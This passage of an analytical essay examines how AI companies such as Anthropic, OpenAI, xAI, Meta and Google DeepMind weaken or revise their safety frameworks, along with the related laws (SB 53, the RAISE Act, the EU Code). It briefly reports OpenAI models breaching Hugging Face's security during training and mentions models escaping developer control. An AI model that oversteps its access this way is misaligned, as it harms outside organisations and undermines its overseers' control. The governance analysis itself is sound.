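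The other edit changed the condition for withholding a model. Meta had promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome". After the edit, the condition referred to "a threat scenario", Meta's term for a particular way of causing such an outcome. The new wording is more precise and easier to test, but it might not cover a model that helps someone cause the same catastrophe by a route Meta has not described.

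A third edit changed "i.e." to "e.g." in Meta's definition of a new danger, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu did not count this as material, but another reader might, because under Zhu's own codebook a complete list defines what a rule covers, unlike a set of examples.

The edits to other companies' files were minor. For example, two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI deleted "AISI", an abbreviation that government AI institutes use, from a list of organisations it had worked with to identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu found such edits by comparing files on the companies' sites with copies in the Internet Archive. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, also logs unannounced edits to AI companies' policies. Most readers have neither the time nor a reason to compare copies, and two people could quote different texts of Meta's version 1.1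 without realising it.

### How reliable the coding is

The study's most serious limitation, as Zhu acknowledges, is that no second person coded the commitments independently. Zhu wrote the codebook, had the hypothesis in mind and settled the disputed rows. Language models did the rest of the coding, including the reliability checks.

All of the models that classified the commitments were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The classifications do not seem biased in Anthropic's favour, since it has the second-highest share of weakenings. But different versions of Claude may misread certain phrases in the same way, and comparing their results would not reveal this. Repeating the work with another company's models would be an easy test, and Zhu has released the material needed to do it.

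In checks, the coding was more reliable for the direction of changes than for disclosure. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows, and Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If two coders disagreed on 20% of rows and chance would produce 50%, alpha would be 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Each model scored 0.92 on whether a commitment had become stronger, weaker or stayed the same, but they scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

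Almost all of these disagreements were over whether to code a revision as "announced" or "partly announced". The difference between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction, which is the least reliable part of the coding. The difference remained after Zhu's corrections but narrowed from 25 percentage points (75% against 50%) to 18 (70% against 52%).

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how specific a mention must be to count as a partial announcement.

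On the 50-row sample, the two additional models classified 77% and 78% of changes to existing commitments as weakenings, against 85% under Zhu's codes. This suggests that the overall 75% could be several points too high, but it is very unlikely that most changes were strengthenings. It is unknown whether these rates are unusual. Zhu had no comparable figures for documents such as banks' risk policies or airlines' safety manuals, so "two thirds unidentified" may be typical of how organisations describe their own revisions.

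### Scoring frameworks before and after a revision

Another way to compare versions is to score them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored firm promises higher than discretionary ones. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

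xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the assessment, so Stelling and colleagues could see which scores fell. In February 2025, xAI had written that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it wrote only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety cases "will be updated" as it tested them and revised its view of the threats. In version 3.0 this became "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", which lowered its score for oversight.

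These changes made little difference to the overall scores. SaferAI gave xAI 18% and Google DeepMind 20% earlier in 2025, before either revision, and 16% and 20% afterwards. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point between the same two rounds without issuing a new version, so xAI's two-point fall is barely larger than the variation from scoring the same text again. Google DeepMind probably offset its losses with gains elsewhere, since version 3.0 added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and was the only framework to cover all four main risk areas on SaferAI's list.

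An overall score can therefore stay the same while a company withdraws promises that particular readers relied on. The comparison of versions has the opposite bias, because Stelling and colleagues listed only the changes that lowered a score. Zhu's method avoids both problems by tracing every commitment in both directions, but it does not measure how good the framework was to begin with, and a company that made few promises has few to weaken.

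Stelling and colleagues also noted that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework in August 2025. In July, the company had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The draft was not final policy, so xAI may not have broken a promise. But anyone who read only the August version would not have known that the thresholds had existed.

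Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as an example of a more transparent revision because the company published extensive reasons for dropping its promise to pause, the most important change. But Zhu counted many other changes that the company's explanation did not identify.

### The review of July 2026

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR stations carried on 7 July 2026, reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. It was summarising a new third-party review, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is the fourth edition of a report card from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Max Tegmark chairs.

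The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. No company scored above a C+ overall.

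News reports picked up the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. In its summary, the institute says reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the detailed findings, the second phrase comes from one reviewer, who was referring only to Anthropic's retreat.

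The evidence is also uneven across the four companies. Anthropic plainly withdrew a promise. The reviewer's complaint about OpenAI concerned its competitor clause, while its rule on safeguards during development, which later applied to Astra, was still in force. None of the 37 indicators measures whether companies disclose their revisions, so WBUR's word "quietly" does not come from the grading either. The word fits many of the changes Zhu traced, but not Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0.

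Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities, such as those that credit companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, or for answering the institute's survey. These two are outside the area that covers safety frameworks, so they do not affect those grades.

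All three studies conclude that companies have loosened important commitments, but they are not fully independent because they partly rely on the same readings of the same passages. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. Zhu used several of the changes that Stelling and colleagues had found as worked examples to guide the coding. Zhu's full trace of both versions adds the most new evidence.

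The index also covers what companies do, which a comparison of texts cannot show. Its reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because a variety of outside groups test its models. So OpenAI had kept up much of the outside testing that its framework stopped promising in 2025. But the company told the institute that outsiders had finished their tests only "after some period of broad internal use". Under its present framework, OpenAI can decide how much access outsiders get and when.

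## Legal duties when a framework changes

California and the European Union regulate what a developer must disclose when it revises its safety framework, and similar rules take effect in New York on 1 January 2027. None of these rules prohibits a company from weakening a promise. The California and New York laws require the company to publish the new text and explain the change. The European rules also limit what a framework may contain, but developers can choose whether to sign up to them.

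### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies its framework rules only to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. It doesn't specify what the company must promise on any of them. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That is probably enough on outside assessment, because the law requires only a description of the company's approach.

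SB 53 requires the company to review its framework at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define the term, so the company is the first to judge whether a change needs explaining. Zhu applies the word "material" to each commitment, whereas the law applies it to the framework as a whole. A company could therefore argue that one altered threshold is too small to be material.

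If a company breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Outsiders may not be able to detect a breach, so the law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report one.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it imposes the same duties as SB 53 to publish and comply with a framework, review it annually, and republish it with a justification after a material change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. They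 are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

New York could still end up stricter than California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. It could perhaps use that power to define a material change. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

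### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Code creates no binding obligations. Developers sign it to meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act, but may also do so by other means.

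The European Commission could enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, obtaining access to a model or recalling it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Each time a signatory updates its framework, it must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The signatory must give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of approving the update. But it has to publish a summary of the framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information.

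The Code also restricts how far a signatory can loosen its framework. For the main risks, the developer must define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The developer has wide discretion because it writes its own test of what is acceptable, but it must justify that test to the AI Office.

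A signatory's framework must also be at least "state-of-the-art". The Code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. Much as European transport regulation does, this holds each company to the standard of the leading developers, so it can't justify a lower standard by pointing to a careless competitor.

One of the Code's rules does depend on competitors. A signatory need not protect a model against theft if the weights of a more capable model are publicly available. That is reasonable, since a thief could download the better model instead. But when a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, every signatory immediately loses the duty to protect its weaker models.

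### A revision that drops a number

Suppose a developer is covered by SB 53 and has signed the Code. It promises stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 25 of 50 simulated attacks on computer networks. Its newest unreleased model succeeds in 23. On Monday 1 March 2027, the board changes the promise to cover models that "substantially" increase what attackers can do, instead of those that reach 25 successes.

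Under SB 53, the developer has until 31 March to publish the new text and a justification. It could truthfully write that fixed scores go out of date as tests improve, without mentioning the old figure or the 46%. It would have more trouble calling the edit just a clarification, because the law bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

The AI Office would have the new text and the changelog by 8 March. It should already have the previous version, so it could compare the two versions.

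| Fact about the revision | The public, under SB 53 | The AI Office, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | By 31 March | By 8 March |
| Company's reason | By 31 March | By 8 March |
| Old limit of 50% | From a saved copy, or if the company mentions it | From the earlier framework |
| Model's score of 46% | Perhaps in a summary of test results at release | In a detailed report before release |

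Suppose the model improves and succeeds in 28 attacks on 15 March. The old text would have required stronger safeguards. Under the new text, the developer can decide the increase is not substantial and release the model without them. The public might not yet know the rule had changed. SB 53 does not settle which version the company must follow before it publishes the new one.

The AI Office could object that "substantially" is not measurable. The objection might fail, because a tier can be measurable without containing a number. OpenAI calls its tiers for cyberattacks "measurable thresholds", although they describe abilities in words, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. But that description, unlike "substantially", is at least specific enough to test.

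xAI made a similar change on 30 June 2026, when it replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a qualitative criterion. xAI belongs to SpaceX, so it probably meets SB 53's revenue test. If the change was material, the company had until 30 July to publish a justification, but Zhu found no published account of the revision. Whether this broke the law is a question only the Attorney General can take to court.

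### Reasons to promise less

Under SB 53, the promises in a company's framework are more credible, because breaking one can bring a penalty as well as damage the company's reputation. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since the state can't penalise a company for failing to do something it only said it "may" do.

The penalties alone are too small to worry a large company. Suppose a framework contains 40 firm promises and the company has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a year. It should expect two breaches and at most $2 million in penalties, or 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company SB 53 covers. Bad publicity and related lawsuits would probably cost it more. But it can easily halve the risk by changing "will" to "may" in half of the promises, which the law allows with only a new text and a justification. It can also withdraw a promise it is about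 to break.

A company can also limit its legal exposure by putting its legal commitments in a separate document. Anthropic has done this since December 2025 with its Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI did the same in May 2026. It names its Frontier Governance Framework as the document SB 53 requires and uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

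This division leaves some of the most important promises in the voluntary documents. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but that promise was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If the law applies only to the compliance document, Anthropic did not have to justify the change, although it did so at length. SB 53 would likewise not require OpenAI to publish a justification if it lowered its safeguards under the competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework, though the clause itself requires an announcement.

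A court might not accept the division between a company's legally required framework and its voluntary policies. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the voluntary policies. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to any document, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

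There is a good argument for allowing separate documents. If the state could penalise a company for missing any published safety goal, the company would probably publish fewer ambitious goals, and Anthropic might never have issued its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Moving a promise into a compliance document can also give it legal force. Anthropic's plans for security audits became vaguer when it moved them to the Frontier Compliance Framework, but California can now enforce what remains. Zhu records relocation as a separate outcome but counts it with weakenings and removals in the overall 75%, which may be too harsh in this case.

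In its compliance document, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. SB 53 requires only the justification. But a company must comply with its own framework, so Anthropic now has a legal duty to publish the changelog too, at least until it removes the promise.

However, outsiders can't check the document's existing changelog because, as Zhu found, Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions. The withdrawal may be routine, and SB 53 does not require companies to keep old versions online. But Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can check changes to that policy more easily than changes to the document written to satisfy the law.

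### Proposals for stronger rules

Zhu argues that a developer should have to list every material change, because a justification explains why a framework changed but may not identify what changed. Anthropic published version 3.0 less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and its long explanation of the revision left out a lot. Under Zhu's proposal, the list for the imagined revision above would have to give the old limit of 50% and the new wording. The European changelog is closer to such a list than Zhu's criticism suggests, because it must describe how the framework changed. However, it doesn't need an entry for each change and may never become public.

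Even under a duty to list changes, the company would decide which ones were material. A list for version 3.0 would have had 86 entries, and readers could have missed the removal of the promise to pause. Companies might also make fewer specific commitments so that they had less to report later. I think the list would still be worth requiring, together with the old text and a short summary of the main changes. But it would not set a minimum safety standard, because a company could remove every safeguard it had and still comply by listing the removals.

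OpenAI's proposal would create a narrow legal duty. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's own models had done this to Hugging Face in July without triggering SB 53's reporting rules, most of which concern deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm.

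This proposal would require every covered developer to monitor its models, and none could remove the duty by revising its framework. OpenAI would benefit commercially, since it had already accepted the cost of extra monitoring and its rivals would now face a similar one. That is no reason to reject the rule, because a legal minimum keeps careful companies from falling behind by making their rivals share the cost. However, the proposal closely fits the accident OpenAI had just had, and it would leave companies free to change their capability thresholds and their promises to pause.

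The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of a company's safety work but has no legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to examine the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

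An outside auditor could reveal that a company was not following its own rules, which comparing published texts can't do. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. The accord revives the idea in voluntary form. It doesn't set a minimum standard, though, because each company still designs the controls that its auditor checks, and could weaken them and pass the next audit. The text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law "over time".

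Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which Politico published on 16 October, would give the government some power to block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

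That would set a minimum standard that no company could edit, but a very low one. A model could cross every capability threshold in its developer's framework without posing a danger that the government could prove was imminent. The law Amodei called for six weeks later, with limits tied to capability levels, would be much stronger.

Critics of Anthropic's draft preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Stanciuc reports that they objected to the draft's lack of standards or licensing for the independent evaluators who would check models. Developers could pay the evaluators who assessed them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, so competition could lower standards among evaluators as well as developers. The draft contains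 one safeguard against this, a requirement that evaluators report any imminent risk they find to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. If Congress passed the leaked version without a federal disclosure rule, California might no longer be able to require developers to publish or justify changes to their frameworks.

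## Whether a weakened commitment was ceremonial

A publication law can require a company to explain why it weakened a promise, but readers still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The promise may have been ceremonial, made for outsiders to see without ever constraining the company. Or the company may have corrected a badly designed rule, or abandoned a sincere promise that became too burdensome.

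### Ceremony, correction and abandonment

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal structures for ceremonial reasons, because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from daily work so that neither disrupts the other. A safety framework could work this way, reassuring regulators and recruits while the people who schedule releases carry on as before. Nobody would have to lie, because the staff who wrote the framework could sincerely believe in it.

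In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson described how an organisation that faces conflicting demands can satisfy some people with words and others with actions. An AI developer might give safety campaigners a strict policy and its customers a new model. A strict policy can even make lax conduct easier, because the people who wanted caution have already received something.

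If a commitment was ceremonial, outsiders should find no launch that it delayed and no budget that it changed. The company should also have had little need to rewrite it, because a company can ignore a rule that nobody enforces. A rewrite is therefore some evidence that somebody inside thought the rule might constrain the company.

A company that corrects a flaw in a rule should be able to say what it learned, and the new rule should fix that flaw and leave the rest alone. Corrections should also sometimes make a framework stricter, since there is no reason for every design mistake to have made it too cautious.

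Abandonment is an example of what economists call time inconsistency, where the best plan to announce today may not be the one its maker will want to carry out later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants no houses there announces that it will not build flood defences. Once people have built houses anyway, its best choice is to protect them, so anyone who foresees this will build.

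Some invented figures show how a developer could face the same problem. In 2023 it expects a promise to pause to earn it trust from customers, recruits and lawmakers worth $100 million. It sees a 10% chance that it will have to pause, and a pause would cost $600 million. The expected cost is $60 million, so it makes the promise and intends to keep it. Three years later the promise requires a pause. The company already has the $100 million benefit, and breaking its word would now cost $250 million in lost trust, much less than the pause. It breaks the promise even though its values and its view of the danger are the same as in 2023.

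If the developer had worked this out in 2023, it would have known it would break its promise, and the promise would have been close to ceremonial. It would keep the promise only if breaking it cost more than $600 million.

All three explanations are about why a company changed a rule. Its failure to mention the change needs a separate explanation, which can be innocent. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way that hierarchy, specialisation and paperwork can stop people from seeing the importance of what their colleagues know, even if nobody is hiding anything. When a company revises a framework, specialists may rewrite it, someone else may summarise their work, and a third person may shorten the summary, each leaving out what looks minor.

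Structural secrecy should hide strengthenings about as often as weakenings, and Zhu found roughly this pattern among changes that companies left out altogether. Structural secrecy explains less well why companies that did mention a change described strengthenings more clearly than weakenings.

### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy prompted the fullest public argument about whether a weakened commitment had been sincere. Some participants had helped design the original policy or had vouched for it to outsiders.

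Holden Karnofsky wrote the main defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in a personal capacity. GovAI says he led the rewrite. He worked with METR on the basic idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later.

Karnofsky's account contains good evidence that part of the old policy was not ceremonial. To stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic needed classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests. Many departments with other priorities had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide on exemptions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's systems would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. He is less sure that the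 effort was worth it.

The security standard is a weaker example. Staff disagreed about whether it covered sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks that if it did not, Anthropic would probably have met the standard even without the limits it imposed on data leaving its systems.

He bases his case for correction on how the tests turned out. The original design assumed that a model would cross a visible line, after which the company could raise the alarm and governments might act. Instead, Anthropic spent a long time in what he calls a "grey zone". It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. Nine months later, despite a large research effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a pause in those circumstances would have looked like a false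 alarm.

Karnofsky also describes a flaw that is harder to separate from the burden of keeping the commitment. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he did not want its judgement under that pressure.

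The pressure to avoid triggering the rule was a real defect in it, but people inside a company that was abandoning its commitment would see the same pressure. Nobody would have felt much of it if the rule had required little of Anthropic. Anthropic could have tried to remove the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, while keeping the consequence. Karnofsky's best reply is that this kind of outside review was still experimental, and that a long pause by one company would have harmed safety as well as profits. Whether the change corrected the rule or abandoned the commitment then depends largely on whether he is right about the harm to safety.

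The critics mainly cite what Anthropic's staff had told people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI risk. Habryka recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to a mast. Some also told him that they aimed to protect against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not.

In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3.0, Hubinger defended that reply by saying that he had described where the lines were, without claiming that they would never move. This is a fair reading of his words, and the policy had always allowed revisions. But the critic had been asking whether to feel reassured, and conditions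 for pausing reassure people only if they expect those conditions to stay in place.

Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. A person who makes that forecast probably does not think the policy is for show. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and its estimate had fallen to about zero by April 2026. He replies that senior staff helped write the policy and probably took part in changing it, so it is unclear who could have deceived them. He adds that they gained from the impression the policy gave, which made working at Anthropic more acceptable to people worried about AI.

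Habryka called the old rule unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz took a similar view and thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had broken the rule in practice. But he saw the change as part of a pattern. Many people had understood that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, they were told it had never promised not to.

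He also rejected the argument that the old competitor clause had made the promise conditional all along. That clause applied only if a rival was careless, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first, even if the extra risk is large.

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to prefer it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures. They favoured the last option because they valued honesty about constraints more than a promise the company would not follow.

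Williams and Freund's objection to the competitor clause also applies to version 3.0, since Anthropic can still argue in a Risk Report that its models add little risk. They also admit that they had never thought a pause likely. That makes the loss seem smaller to them, but it also means that two informed readers already suspected the pause promise would not constrain the company.

The argument resumed in October 2026, after the backlash against Anthropic's leaked draft law. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised the company's response on 19 October and that Dario Amodei replied two days later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine complaints, which include version 3.0, the separate compliance framework, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending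 on using AI to speed up AI research.

Amodei countered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. One was to delay the wider release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which the company had by February but at first shared only with a small group of partners working on cyber defence. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He also said that rivals use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. He conceded that the company had handled some of the episodes on Calvin's list badly, but defended version 3.0 and the compliance framework, saying Anthropic needed the flexibility.

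His list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but much weaker evidence about the pause promise. The policy did not require the company to hold back Mythos, so that decision shows what Anthropic does when it is free to choose. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions involved sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Calvin's list has a similar weakness, because a company could sign large computing deals and still intend to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

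### Tests that outsiders can apply

None of these people can prove what Anthropic's leaders intended in 2023. Outsiders can learn more from the circumstances of a revision, though some are much more informative than others.

If a company had lost a contract or delayed a product to keep a commitment before weakening it, the commitment was not purely ceremonial. The absence of such a sacrifice is weaker evidence that the commitment was ceremonial, because the company may never have had to make one. As far as outsiders know, the conditions for a pause under Anthropic's old policy never arose, so the fact that Anthropic never paused does not show that it would have refused to.

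Timing also matters, because evidence of a design flaw can turn up at any time, but a company has most reason to escape a rule shortly before it applies. A late change therefore counts against correction, but it does much less to separate ceremony from abandonment. Karnofsky predicts in his post that a company which made a promise to look good will drop it "at the point where it would clearly bite", and that is also when a sincere company faces the sacrifices its promise requires.

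A company can avoid suspicion on this test by acting early. Karnofsky argued against waiting until the "last possible moment", partly because a late change would send rivals a worse signal and partly because that moment might come soon. Early notice is fairer to people who rely on a promise, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the company is escaping a commitment or routinely updating it.

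A stated reason is more useful if outsiders can check it. Karnofsky cites RAND's judgement that its fifth and highest level of security is not currently possible, and anyone can look that up. But version 3.0 recommends security near the fourth level, so the citation supports his case less than it seems to. His account of pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments may be more important, but nobody outside the company can check it.

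If a company has only corrected a mistake, the new rule should protect people about as well as the old one. GovAI notes that Anthropic used to plan strict future safeguards by default and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now plans looser ones by default and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic describes its recommendations to the industry as the measures needed to keep AI safe. If it does less than it recommends, its plans are inadequate by its own account.

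Karnofsky answers that an unattainable standard protects nobody. He compares the new roadmap to a personal record, arguing that a runner goes faster by chasing that than by chasing a world record. He may be right about what motivates people, but the old policy would also have held a model back until the company met the standard, while a runner who misses a personal record can still enter the next race.

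Disclosure is easy to check, but readers can overrate it as evidence. Anthropic has posted a redline with every version from 3.1 to 3.4, which suggests it isn't trying to hide its edits. An omission by itself is weak evidence of bad faith, because companies also leave out changes that would make them look good. It is stronger evidence when the missing item is important and the rest of the account is detailed.

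A sincere company that gave way to pressure should also restore its promise once the pressure eases. Competition among AI developers has not eased since 2023, so nobody has been able to apply this test properly. A rough substitute is to look at how a company behaves when it has room for some restraint. According to Eadicicco, Amodei said the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. That reason is close to the condition that would have triggered a pause under the 2023 policy, but Anthropic did not restore the rule requiring one.

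Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause probably does not qualify, particularly as investors seemed untroubled.

Another substitute test is whether the company supports a law that would bind everyone. A developer that dropped a promise only because its rivals would not match it should support such a law, while one that never wanted the constraint should oppose it. GovAI wrote in March that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own argument required. The law Amodei proposed in November goes much further than the bill Anthropic drafted in October, so the company's record on this test improved during the year, although proposing a law requires far less sacrifice than pausing.

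### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should change an outsider's mind. All the probabilities here are invented.

Suppose that an outsider starts with even odds that a commitment was ceremonial. The company then revises its framework. The outsider thinks it would weaken the commitment with probability 0.9 if it was ceremonial and 0.7 if it was not. After seeing a weakening, the outsider's belief that the commitment was ceremonial becomes:

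(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or about 56%

An outsider can infer little about whether a commitment was ceremonial from the fact that a company weakened it, because the weakening was likely either way. The company may have been correcting a rule, abandoning a sincere promise or discarding a ceremonial one, and all three usually produce a looser text.

Now suppose the outsider learns that the company did not disclose the change and made it just before the rule would have applied. Among weakened commitments, this combination has probability 0.5 if the commitment was ceremonial and 0.1 if it was not. The belief becomes:

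(0.45 × 0.5) ÷ (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.1) = 0.225 ÷ 0.26, or about 87%

What matters is the ratio between the two probabilities. It is about 1.3 for the weakening and 5 for the late, undisclosed change.

The answer is only as good as the assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Belief that the commitment was ceremonial |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Ceremonial commitments are weakened with probability 0.5, not 0.9 | 78% |
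| Abandonment and correction have separate probabilities | 72% |
| A late, undisclosed change has probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 | 66% |
| The starting belief is 20%, not 50% | 62% |

The 0.9 figure is especially doubtful because a company that already ignores a promise may not bother to rewrite it. If the figure is 0.5, a weakening alone lowers the outsider's belief that the commitment was ceremonial from 50% to about 42%.

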